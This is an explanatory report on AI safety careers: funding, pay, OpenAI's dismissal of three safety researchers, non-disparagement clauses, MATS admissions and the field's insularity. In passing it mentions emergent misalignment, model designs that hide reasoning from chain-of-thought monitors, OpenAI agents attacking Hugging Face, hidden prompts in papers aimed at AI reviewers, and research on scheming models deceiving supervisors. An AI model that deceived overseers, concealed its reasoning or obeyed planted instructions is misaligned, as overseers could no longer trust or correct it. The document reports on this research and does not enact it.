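The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and plans to make grants that are typically under $150,000. It accepts applications at any time and aims to answer quickly, but it has not promised to answer by a set deadline and warned that the first few months would be slower. Its seed money would pay for about 11 grants the size of the debate applicant's, or 36 grants of $25,000, so it needs to find more donors soon.

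Donors don't have much to judge the Transformative AI Fund by yet. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can expects to evaluate new funds in early 2027, by which time the Transformative AI Fund should have made some grants. The debate applicant can now apply to several funders that did not exist when the old fund opened. Most are new or small, so she can't yet tell which will still be there when she needs a renewal.

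### Computing as a second budget

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They would suit the debate applicant well because she needs a model she can retrain.

The credits would be worth much less than $50,000 to her, though, because she had planned to spend only $10,000 on computing. She could use the full amount to run five times as many debates, with models of different sizes, and see whether the judges do worse as the debaters become more capable. But if the judges and physicians also had to work five times as long, their fees would rise from $15,000 to $75,000, and she would have to raise another $60,000 in cash.

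Access to models is a separate problem. A researcher can usually pay to send questions to a leading company's model, but she needs the company's cooperation to study its internal activity or retrain it freely. The company might also object to someone training its model to give bad medical advice, even for a good reason. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but they tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, so a researcher who uses them would learn less about the systems that worry her most.

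Thinking Machines Lab wants research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. This might happen to her misleading debater. She would then have to check whether it was arguing badly because debate exposes lies or because the training had damaged it in some other way, and her grant may not cover the extra time.

### What the alternatives pay

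The grant leaves the debate applicant about as well off as a doctoral student. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays $37,000 a year for three years and accepts about 16% of applicants. A student who pays ordinary income tax on it keeps roughly $34,000. The applicant already has a doctorate, but a new graduate could get about the same income from a fellowship, and would also have a supervisor and earn a degree.

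| Position | Pay before tax | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher with the $80,000 grant | $50,000 after research costs, with no benefits | A year, if she avoids delays |
| Doctoral student with an NSF fellowship | $37,000, with an allowance for tuition | Three years |
| Researcher at METR | More than $250,000 in advertisements from 2025 | Open-ended, but dependent on donations |
| Safety researcher at a leading AI company | Medians of about $200,000 to $360,000 in estimates from around 2024, plus shares at some companies | Open-ended, but with a risk of dismissal |

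METR competes with AI companies for staff, so its pay is a poor guide to pay at smaller nonprofits, which is often much lower. The company figures are rough estimates and probably too low by now. At the high end, Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported in March 2026 that researchers choosing between competing offers had obtained packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though very few safety researchers will ever get such an offer.

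Getting one of these jobs may have become harder for newcomers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study covers one company, and a smaller share of a fast-growing workforce can still mean more junior jobs. Hiring managers at Anthropic also put more emphasis than before on autonomy and judgement, and someone who has run her own project for a year has some evidence of both.

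The number of researchers who leave the field because of money is hard to estimate, because public grant databases omit rejected applicants and don't record what grantees did after their grants ended. EA Funds warns that slow decisions push people towards a doctorate or a safer job. This is plausible, but EA Funds was also trying to raise money for a faster fund.

Personal accounts may also understate the damage, because people who stayed in the field are more likely to write about their finances on its forums than people who left. Some who left may blame a funder that rejected their work because it wasn't good enough. Even a complete list of departures would need interpreting, because a grantee who joins Anthropic's safety staff has given up independence but is still working on the problem.

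### Publishing from inside a company

AI companies do let their staff publish safety research. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Their co-authors included leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Outsiders can't count the papers companies delay or stop, because those leave no public record.

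The most closely guarded information can also be the most important for safety. A new model design might let a system do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor, and companies treat such designs as trade secrets. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's but told its own staff not to share model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

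Researchers who work at AI companies can at least argue with the people who make these decisions. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (November 2026), Wiblin argued that companies respond to criticism from staff partly because they fear losing them. This is an advantage over living on grants, but it depends on employees feeling safe enough to speak.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

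Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI development. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read.

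Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a news site published claims about the design of its latest model on 1 September. The company's security team reportedly asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

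OpenAI said in a first statement on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). After the three published an open letter, OpenAI added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints this second statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders say they have never fired anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

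The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

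Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, since they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. But one investigation into a leak could have found a different violation by each person. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers cannot prove what its managers were thinking. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he attributed to OpenAI's track record. That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of OpenAI, but not evidence about what these three people did.

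The dismissals can affect other researchers whichever account is right. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. If researchers can lose their jobs over such contacts without a written explanation, their colleagues may decide to avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders, though this account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help OpenAI if its complaint is justified.

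### Promises never to criticise an employer

A researcher who leaves an AI company may not be free to speak about it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's finding that they could not admit the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

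OpenAI dropped the agreement after Piper's report, but the agreement's effects were hard to trace. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed it. Only five of them had publicly reported that the company had released them. Some of the others were working on AI policy or safety evaluations. If they didn't criticize OpenAI, readers could not tell whether they approved of the company or had promised to keep quiet.

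A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract banned her for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also left, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current staff in Britain then checked their contracts and some found the same clause.

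Under British law, an employer cannot use a contract to stop workers from making a protected disclosure, meaning a report in the public interest of something like a crime or a danger to health and safety. But someone who thinks Google is developing AI too fast may not have evidence of any particular failure that the law recognises. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable, and so thought it must be meant to intimidate people.

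Google says it has always encouraged open discussion of safety. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that Google has removed the lifelong restriction for new hires, and that an executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. New hires at DeepMind in London can therefore criticise the company after leaving, but staff on the old contract have to rely on the executive's assurance. Employees want the restriction removed from existing contracts too.

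## How do training programmes decide who gets in?

Many newcomers to AI safety get their first serious reference from a training programme. These programmes last a few weeks or months, and most accept people who have never worked on the subject. The best-known fellowship, MATS, offered places to fewer than 6% of its applicants in summer 2026. MATS tests applicants centrally, but experienced researchers, called mentors, choose whom they want to supervise. There are far fewer mentors than capable applicants.

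### The usual route

A newcomer can approach a research career in five steps:

1. An introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, explains why advanced AI might be dangerous and what people are doing about it.
2. A technical bootcamp teaches the engineering. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a course of four to five weeks in London. ARENA had 29 participants in early 2026.
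3. A part-time project gives the newcomer a first mentor. SPAR arranges these remotely and pays no stipend, so it can take around 300 people at a time.
4. A full-time fellowship, such as MATS or the one at Anthropic, pays her to do research under a mentor for several months.
5. She then looks for a job or a grant.

Naci Cankaya, who studies how countries could check that others are keeping to an AI agreement, took roughly this route. According to MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, Cankaya went from a master's degree in physics through SPAR and MATS to a job at MIRI.

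Many people skip the earlier programmes. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that only 15% of those from MATS had done another fellowship first. Thirteen had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. The real numbers are probably higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious courses.

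Anthropic's fellowship works partly as a long job trial, and more than 35% of past fellows joined the company's safety staff full-time. It started in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and pays fellows $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Applicants don't need a doctorate or published papers, but they must program well in Python. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, skills Anthropic also needs to build more capable models.

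MATS pays less but covers more of a fellow's costs. Its 12-week programme starting in January 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing. The debate applicant's grant would have left her less than the MATS stipend to live on, and she would have paid her own rent.

### How MATS chooses

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) asks applicants for two written answers and the names of two referees, and gives them all a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then take one or two longer tests of technical skill and research judgement, including three to five hours of coding. Those who pass apply to "streams", which are mentors or groups of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors may interview them or set them a trial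 task, and then rank the ones they want. MATS makes offers by matching these rankings with the applicants' own.

Each stream used to review its own applications from the start. MATS introduced a central review for summer 2026, and published the results in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by an AI model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
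| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview or trial task | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before any mentor had seen the applications. A language model graded each one, and for the empirical track MATS combined the grades like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

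Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical skills score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The relevance score was 1 if the applicant's experience was directly related to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was close and 0.6 if it was distant.

Suppose the debate applicant gets 7 out of 10 for research, with full relevance, 7, 6 and 5 for the three technical skills, and 6 for soft skills. She scores 6.6. Suppose a mathematician gets 9 for research, 3 for machine learning, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and the same 6 for soft skills. If his experience counts as only distantly relevant, he scores 5.2. With full relevance, he would have scored 7.0 and ranked above her. MATS has a separate track for theory, where he would probably do better, but a theorist who wanted to move into experiments would be at a large disadvantage.

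MATS (2026) has also checked its selection methods against the ratings that mentors gave fellows in earlier programmes. Over three programmes, scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. The analysis recommended relying on the test less or dropping it. However, MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. If the test kept out people who could not program well enough to do the work, the differences in skill among those admitted might not matter much.

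Everything MATS knew from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive programmes. The analysis rounds this to "at most ~25%", although one of its own figures is 34%. Most of the variation is unexplained, so a rejection is weak evidence of how an applicant would have done. Applying again is often worthwhile. Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. MATS doesn't yet know whether applicants improve between attempts or whether stronger applicants are more likely to reapply.

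AI has also made applications to training programmes harder to judge. MATS's *Autumn 2026* forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. MATS also used a language model to grade applications.

### How many capable people does MATS refuse?

In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on a waiting list, a third of the 189 people its mentors had ranked. At least one mentor had therefore seen each of them as a possible fellow. If they were all capable, MATS initially had too few places for its capable applicants.

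The number could be much higher. Mentors thought 519 applicants were worth an interview or a trial task. If all of them could have done useful research, MATS refused or waitlisted 393 capable people, about three for every offer it made. That assumes too much, since mentors hold interviews partly to find out who isn't good enough, but the central scores had probably already removed some capable people. MATS would have to refuse just as many applicants even if a perfect test changed which ones.

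MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, it would have needed about 158 mentors to take everyone ranked for a stream, and more than 430 to take everyone who got an interview or a trial task.

The competition has become much harder since the first open round:

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | not given | not given | 33% |
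| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 5.7% received offers |

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years, and that getting into MATS was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

Enough researchers want to mentor at MATS. Its *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for a programme that used 57. For the following winter MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors, according to its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. So the shortage is of mentors whom MATS considers good enough, and perhaps also of the money and office space to support more fellows. MATS could lower its standard for mentors and admit more people, but a poor mentor could waste most of a 12-week fellowship.

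MATS has started running three programmes a year. If each had 120 places, it could take 360 fellows a year. Rejected applicants can try again within months, but many of the same senior researchers would have to find time to supervise more often.

### What the published results can show

MATS says that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January 2026 MATS put the figure at about 80%, and said that around 10% had co-founded safety organisations or research teams, of which Apollo Research is one of the best known. Clay estimated that about 80% of people from all nine fellowships were still in AI safety, but he judged many cases by eye and had no formal definition. He also found about 30 people, or 4.5%, working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

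None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. Suppose a programme reports that 75 of its 100 fellows ended up in the field. It added 15 people if 60 of them would have got there anyway, but 55 if only 20 would have.

MATS picks people who are skilled, motivated and often already involved in the field, so many could presumably have found another fellowship, a doctorate or a job. But a fellowship can still help people who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them there sooner. In an earlier survey, 10% of former fellows told MATS that the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

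Some fellows make a stronger claim. In an announcement inviting applications to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He knows better than anyone how Apollo started, but nobody can check what he would have done without MATS, and a programme seeking applicants will quote its most enthusiastic alumni.

MATS could learn more about its effect on fellows' careers by tracking the people on its waiting list. They resemble the fellows more closely than other rejected applicants do, although mentors ranked them lower and many may have joined a rival programme. If most of them were working in AI safety two years later, it would be hard to argue that MATS had made much difference to whether its fellows entered the field.

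Clay found that 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought was inefficient. A commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three. The debate applicant would be one of them, because she needs four months just to train her debaters, which is longer than the main MATS programme. About 75% of its fellows stay for a paid extension of six to 12 months, and the longer version would give her time to finish the experiment.

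### A mentor's word

A fellowship also helps outsiders judge how good a newcomer is. A grantmaker who has no time to study her research proposal can call a mentor who has worked with her for three months. The mentor can say whether she noticed her own mistakes and what she did when an experiment failed, which is hard to learn from a written application.

Former fellows seem to value this about as much as the training. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked what had helped them, and these were the most common answers:

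| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |

Skills were the most common single answer among fellows. MATS writes that they named skills less often than connections and credentials, but that is true only if one adds the last three rows together. MATS also warns that people with successful careers were more likely to reply.

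Publications also help others judge a researcher's ability, but they take longer. At the end of one early programme, 75% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. After an extension in 2024, MATS found that 75% of fellows had published in some form, and 57% of those had results accepted at a conference. For someone who has just finished the main programme, the mentor's opinion may be the best evidence available.

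Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, but the scores tend to rise and fall together, so they mostly measure a single overall impression. MATS calls this a halo effect. A mentor who likes a fellow's work may rate her highly on things he has hardly seen, and an employer who phones him will hear the same general enthusiasm. MATS therefore decides on extensions by combining the mentor's endorsement with a blind review of the fellow's work. About 80% of recent applicants for extensions got one.

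Recommendations also help people get into MATS. In summer 2026, applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were more likely to make a stream's ranking, and this type of reference was the best predictor. Applicants with references from people in government and policy tended to do worse. Perhaps people at safety organisations judge research better, or perhaps mentors trust people they know. An applicant from outside the field needs one such contact before she can easily make others. That is a good reason to do an unpaid SPAR project, even for someone who already knows how to do research.

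### Too many researchers and too few founders?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start and run organisations. He says that interviews and career guides mostly celebrate research, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. He adds that the field attracts few natural founders, because people who worry about catastrophes tend to be cautious and sceptical, while founders need to take risks.

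His main argument is that mentor applications to MATS are growing by 50% a year, while the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger in eight years. To become ten times larger in that time, it would have to grow by a third every year. He thinks the field needs more founders to build the organisations that would train and employ so many people.

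Kidd admits that many of his claims lack evidence and that, as a founder and field-builder, he has a conflict of interest. Other people have noticed the same imbalance, though. A forum user, guneyulasturker, who planned to start an organisation in another new field, listed a talent pipeline "over-optimized for researchers" as one of AI safety's mistakes.

A commenter on Kidd's post objected that large AI companies can already absorb plenty of safety researchers, so the field could grow without new organisations. More importantly, the commenter argued, the market won't correct a founder who misunderstands the problem. An inexperienced founder might end up selling simulated tasks that AI companies use to train more capable models, and would have plenty of customers. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote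 it. The commenter pointed out that selling such tasks had only recently become very profitable.

The second objection is a good reason to train founders in the subject as well as in management, but it doesn't show that the field has enough founders. Coefficient Giving, which started Project Tailwind to find founders, evidently thinks the field has too few.

MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. It still has no track for people who want to manage researchers, hire staff or keep the accounts at an existing organisation. These jobs matter more as organisations grow. MATS employs research managers who check in with fellows each week and help them when they get stuck, but nearly all its tracks train people to do research.

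### Does growth reward the wrong skills?

The same commenter told Kidd that the typical fellow had become less impressive with each recent programme, and that half of the fellows now couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was false. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently risen.

MATS's later analysis doesn't support either of them well. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four programmes, so they neither rose steadily nor collapsed. Rising coding scores mean little if they don't predict how well fellows do. But steady ratings don't show whether fellows understand existential risk, because the mentors changed too. If new mentors care mainly about engineering, they will give high marks to a good engineer who has never thought much about extinction.

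Kidd accepted part of the criticism. He thinks fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and considers this an improvement. MATS has repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few fellows have shown much interest.

A related worry is that training programmes make fashionable topics more fashionable. Established researchers choose the projects, fellows learn their methods, and some fellows later become mentors. Interpretability is the usual example. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers with similar views. According to Transformer, researchers who study language processing have complained that some newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods.

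After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to reduce interpretability's dominance, support mentors in governance and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. It now has seven tracks, including biosecurity. But in summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people who received offers had applied to the empirical track, some of them alongside other tracks. Another commenter on Kidd's post complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment, in favour of people working on easier but useless ones. Mentors working on AI control or evaluations would disagree about which problems are real.

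Short programmes favour projects that can be finished quickly. Fellows need something to present after 10 or 12 weeks, and a poster about a finished experiment will impress more employers than three months of thinking about what makes something an agent. One mentor has tried to counter this bias by choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. The extension gives other fellows more time, but they first have to produce something for the reviewers.

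### Living near London or San Francisco

MATS is based in Berkeley and London, and ARENA runs its course in a London building where several safety organisations work. People who live nearby can meet mentors before they apply and stay in touch afterwards. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, a researcher who had recently been choosing people for his own team, as saying it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet, whom he would have to vet.

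Kidd's own career is an example. He says he would probably have found it hard to make the contacts he needed to expand MATS without a workshop Lightcone organised in the winter of 2021–22. He also says grantmakers often visit the offices that safety researchers share in Berkeley and London.

The programmes do remove some barriers. MATS says about half its fellows come from outside the United States. It pays for travel and housing and can arrange American J-1 visas, but it can't arrange visas for its London office. People who have trouble getting an American visa can move there only if they already have the right to stay in Britain. MATS sometimes lets people take part remotely or for 20 hours a week, though anyone on a J-1 visa has to be full-time. A parent in Nairobi could ask to do the fellowship from home, if a mentor agreed, but she would miss the lunches and parties where other fellows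 meet future colleagues.

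## Who is recognised as an expert on AI existential risk?

No degree, licence or professional body certifies anyone as an expert on AI existential risk. Universities and journals recognise people through doctorates, peer-reviewed papers and academic positions. The field relies more on forum posts, mentors' references and preprints (papers put online before formal review). A researcher can be well regarded in one system and almost unknown in the other, so getting a grant or visa may depend heavily on which system the grantmaker or immigration officer trusts.

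### Doctorates, papers and professorships

Universities assess new researchers slowly, and a doctorate alone can take six years. Journals and conferences send a researcher's papers to reviewers, who often don't know who wrote them. If she applies for a permanent post, a hiring committee reads her papers and asks professors elsewhere what they think of her.

Academic credentials help people outside the field recognise experts. A legislator's assistant who doesn't know the field's technical terms can still see that a witness is a professor of computer science, and can assume that several people have examined his work closely. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's best interests, but researchers outside the usual institutions can't count on that trust.

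This system is bad at recognising people who start working on a question before it becomes an academic field. Yudkowsky has no degree, and MIRI correctly predicted in 2016 that academic reviewers would find its papers unimpressive. An accepted machine learning paper is also weaker evidence of careful scrutiny than a legislator's assistant would suppose, because reviewing is hard and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers now give the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a major conference, has condemned this and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to write a favourable review.

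### Forum posts and references

Anyone can post on LessWrong, and a good post can quickly attract detailed criticism. The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to Transformer, its moderators require "significant trust" from existing members, which a newcomer can earn by writing good alignment posts on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor with twenty papers on robust machine learning could find it harder to get in than a self-taught writer whose posts the members like.

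Outside the forums, references matter most, especially those from mentors in programmes such as MATS. People in the field also admire original research more than running an organisation. *AI safety undervalues founders* calls this a preference for "wizard power" over "king power".

This system found people whom universities would have ignored, and found them early. But the people who grant recognition already share many beliefs, so if they share a mistake, a newcomer who points it out may look less trustworthy than one who repeats it. The system also misses people who do relevant work but have never thought of writing for a forum.

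A job at a leading AI company impresses people in both systems. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, note that papers from industry tend to get more citations than papers from universities. But the companies decide which of their researchers' papers to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts there, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. A former researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These complaints come from people who left, but they are a reason not to judge company researchers' views only by their published work.

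### Why many researchers avoid journals

In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

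Speed is the more respectable argument against formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they have no time to write. Mainstream researchers have also largely concluded that journals are too slow. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that by the time a conference presents its big papers, people have usually seen them on Twitter.

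The objection that peer review is too slow applies well to a test of this month's model, but less well to work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, which will still be relevant in three months. An author can also post a preprint before submitting the paper for review, so the main drawback of peer review is the time spent writing and revising. The weakest of the reasons Krueger heard is that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague. Colleagues are the people most likely to overlook the same problems as the author.

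Academics have often kept away. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". LessWrong hosts posts on transhumanism and other subjects that many professors find odd or offensive. Krueger wrote that some established researchers place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know too little to notice how much they are missing.

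Saphra also called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, so some of this suspicion is fading. Transformer quotes only about half a dozen researchers, enough to show that the suspicion exists but not how common it is. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, though the article criticises the close circle of funders and grantees that Coefficient Giving belongs to. One Transformer reader saw another problem with this insularity, arguing that people who mostly talk to each other never learn to explain their work to anyone else and publish raw technical papers, whereas climate scientists have learned to make their findings understandable.

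### A study of the field's own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, made the field's way of recognising knowledge their subject. In a 2024 paper they argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They based this on an analysis of four activities:

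- Web forums and career advice, through which newcomers meet the ideas and learn which jobs the community values.
- Forecasting, which produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and what it might do.
- Research papers on how to make AI safer, which members read and discuss on the forums.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

Ahmed and her colleagues think these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risks. In her spare time she reads safety papers from the same forums. Eventually she notices that one community has influenced most of her big decisions and is also shaping what companies and politicians think about AI. Members now work in all of these places, so their ideas would keep spreading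 even if the forums closed, just as they kept spreading after FTX collapsed.

The study describes the AI safety community, and its evidence can't show that the community's beliefs are wrong. It deliberately leaves out other communities, including critics who study present-day harms, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed. In many sciences, young specialists also read the same papers, follow the same advisers and compete for the same prizes.

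A link to the study on one of the field's own forums drew little substantive response. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't tell what the main finding was, and another suggested better formatting. A stronger defence is that for close to a decade very few people outside this circle wanted to work on the problem, so its members had little choice but to rely on each other. That explains how the habits started, but it is a weaker excuse now that universities have plenty of interested students.

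### How rarely do safety and ethics researchers write together?

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased hiring software. Some of them say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers sometimes complain that ethicists' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the two groups. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper like this:

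Safety score = number of safety terms found ÷ number of safety and ethics terms found

A paper that used only safety terms scored 1, and one that used only ethics terms scored 0. 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between. Roytburg and Miller then scored authors by their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same side.

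The study describes these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but its own scoring makes that impossible. Co-authors share their paper's score, so one can't have a pure safety record while the other has a pure ethics record. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must involve authors who have done some of both, as 51% of the authors in the network had. The calculation apparently counted these authors on the side they leaned towards.

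Sharing a score also automatically makes co-authors look alike, so some of the 83.1% would appear even if researchers ignored subject when choosing co-authors. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling doesn't remove this effect.

Their other measures show a smaller gap. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors in five steps from co-author to co-author, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Co-authorship usually depends on a few very busy people, and the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two sides, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled.

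So the two groups do write together less than one would expect, though they are less separate than one would think from the 83.1% figure. Because the study also leaves out preprints and forums, it includes hardly any independent researchers on existential risk, who may well be further from the ethicists than safety researchers who publish at conferences are.

Joint events have helped only a little so far. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both groups, but an academic who works on governance told Bo and colleagues that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

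### Scheming AI and talking apes

A more specific charge is that insularity has led researchers to see things that aren't there. In the 1970s several scientists taught signs to apes and reported that the animals were using language. One of them, Herbert Terrace, later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly copied his trainers. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that research on scheming AI might be repeating this mistake.

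They thought both groups had been too quick to attribute human motives, relied too much on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they also observe that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme, and that these authors belong to a close community that expects superintelligence soon. Such researchers may be inclined to read an ambiguous result as rebellion.

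One answer is that the critics take the danger seriously. Sigal Samuel, a Vox reporter, wrote that this is why they want more careful research. Another is that an anecdote can matter more in safety research than in the study of apes. If one model deceives its supervisors once in a well-documented test, that shows deception is possible, which is enough to deserve attention even without an average. It also doesn't matter who ran the test if other people can repeat it.

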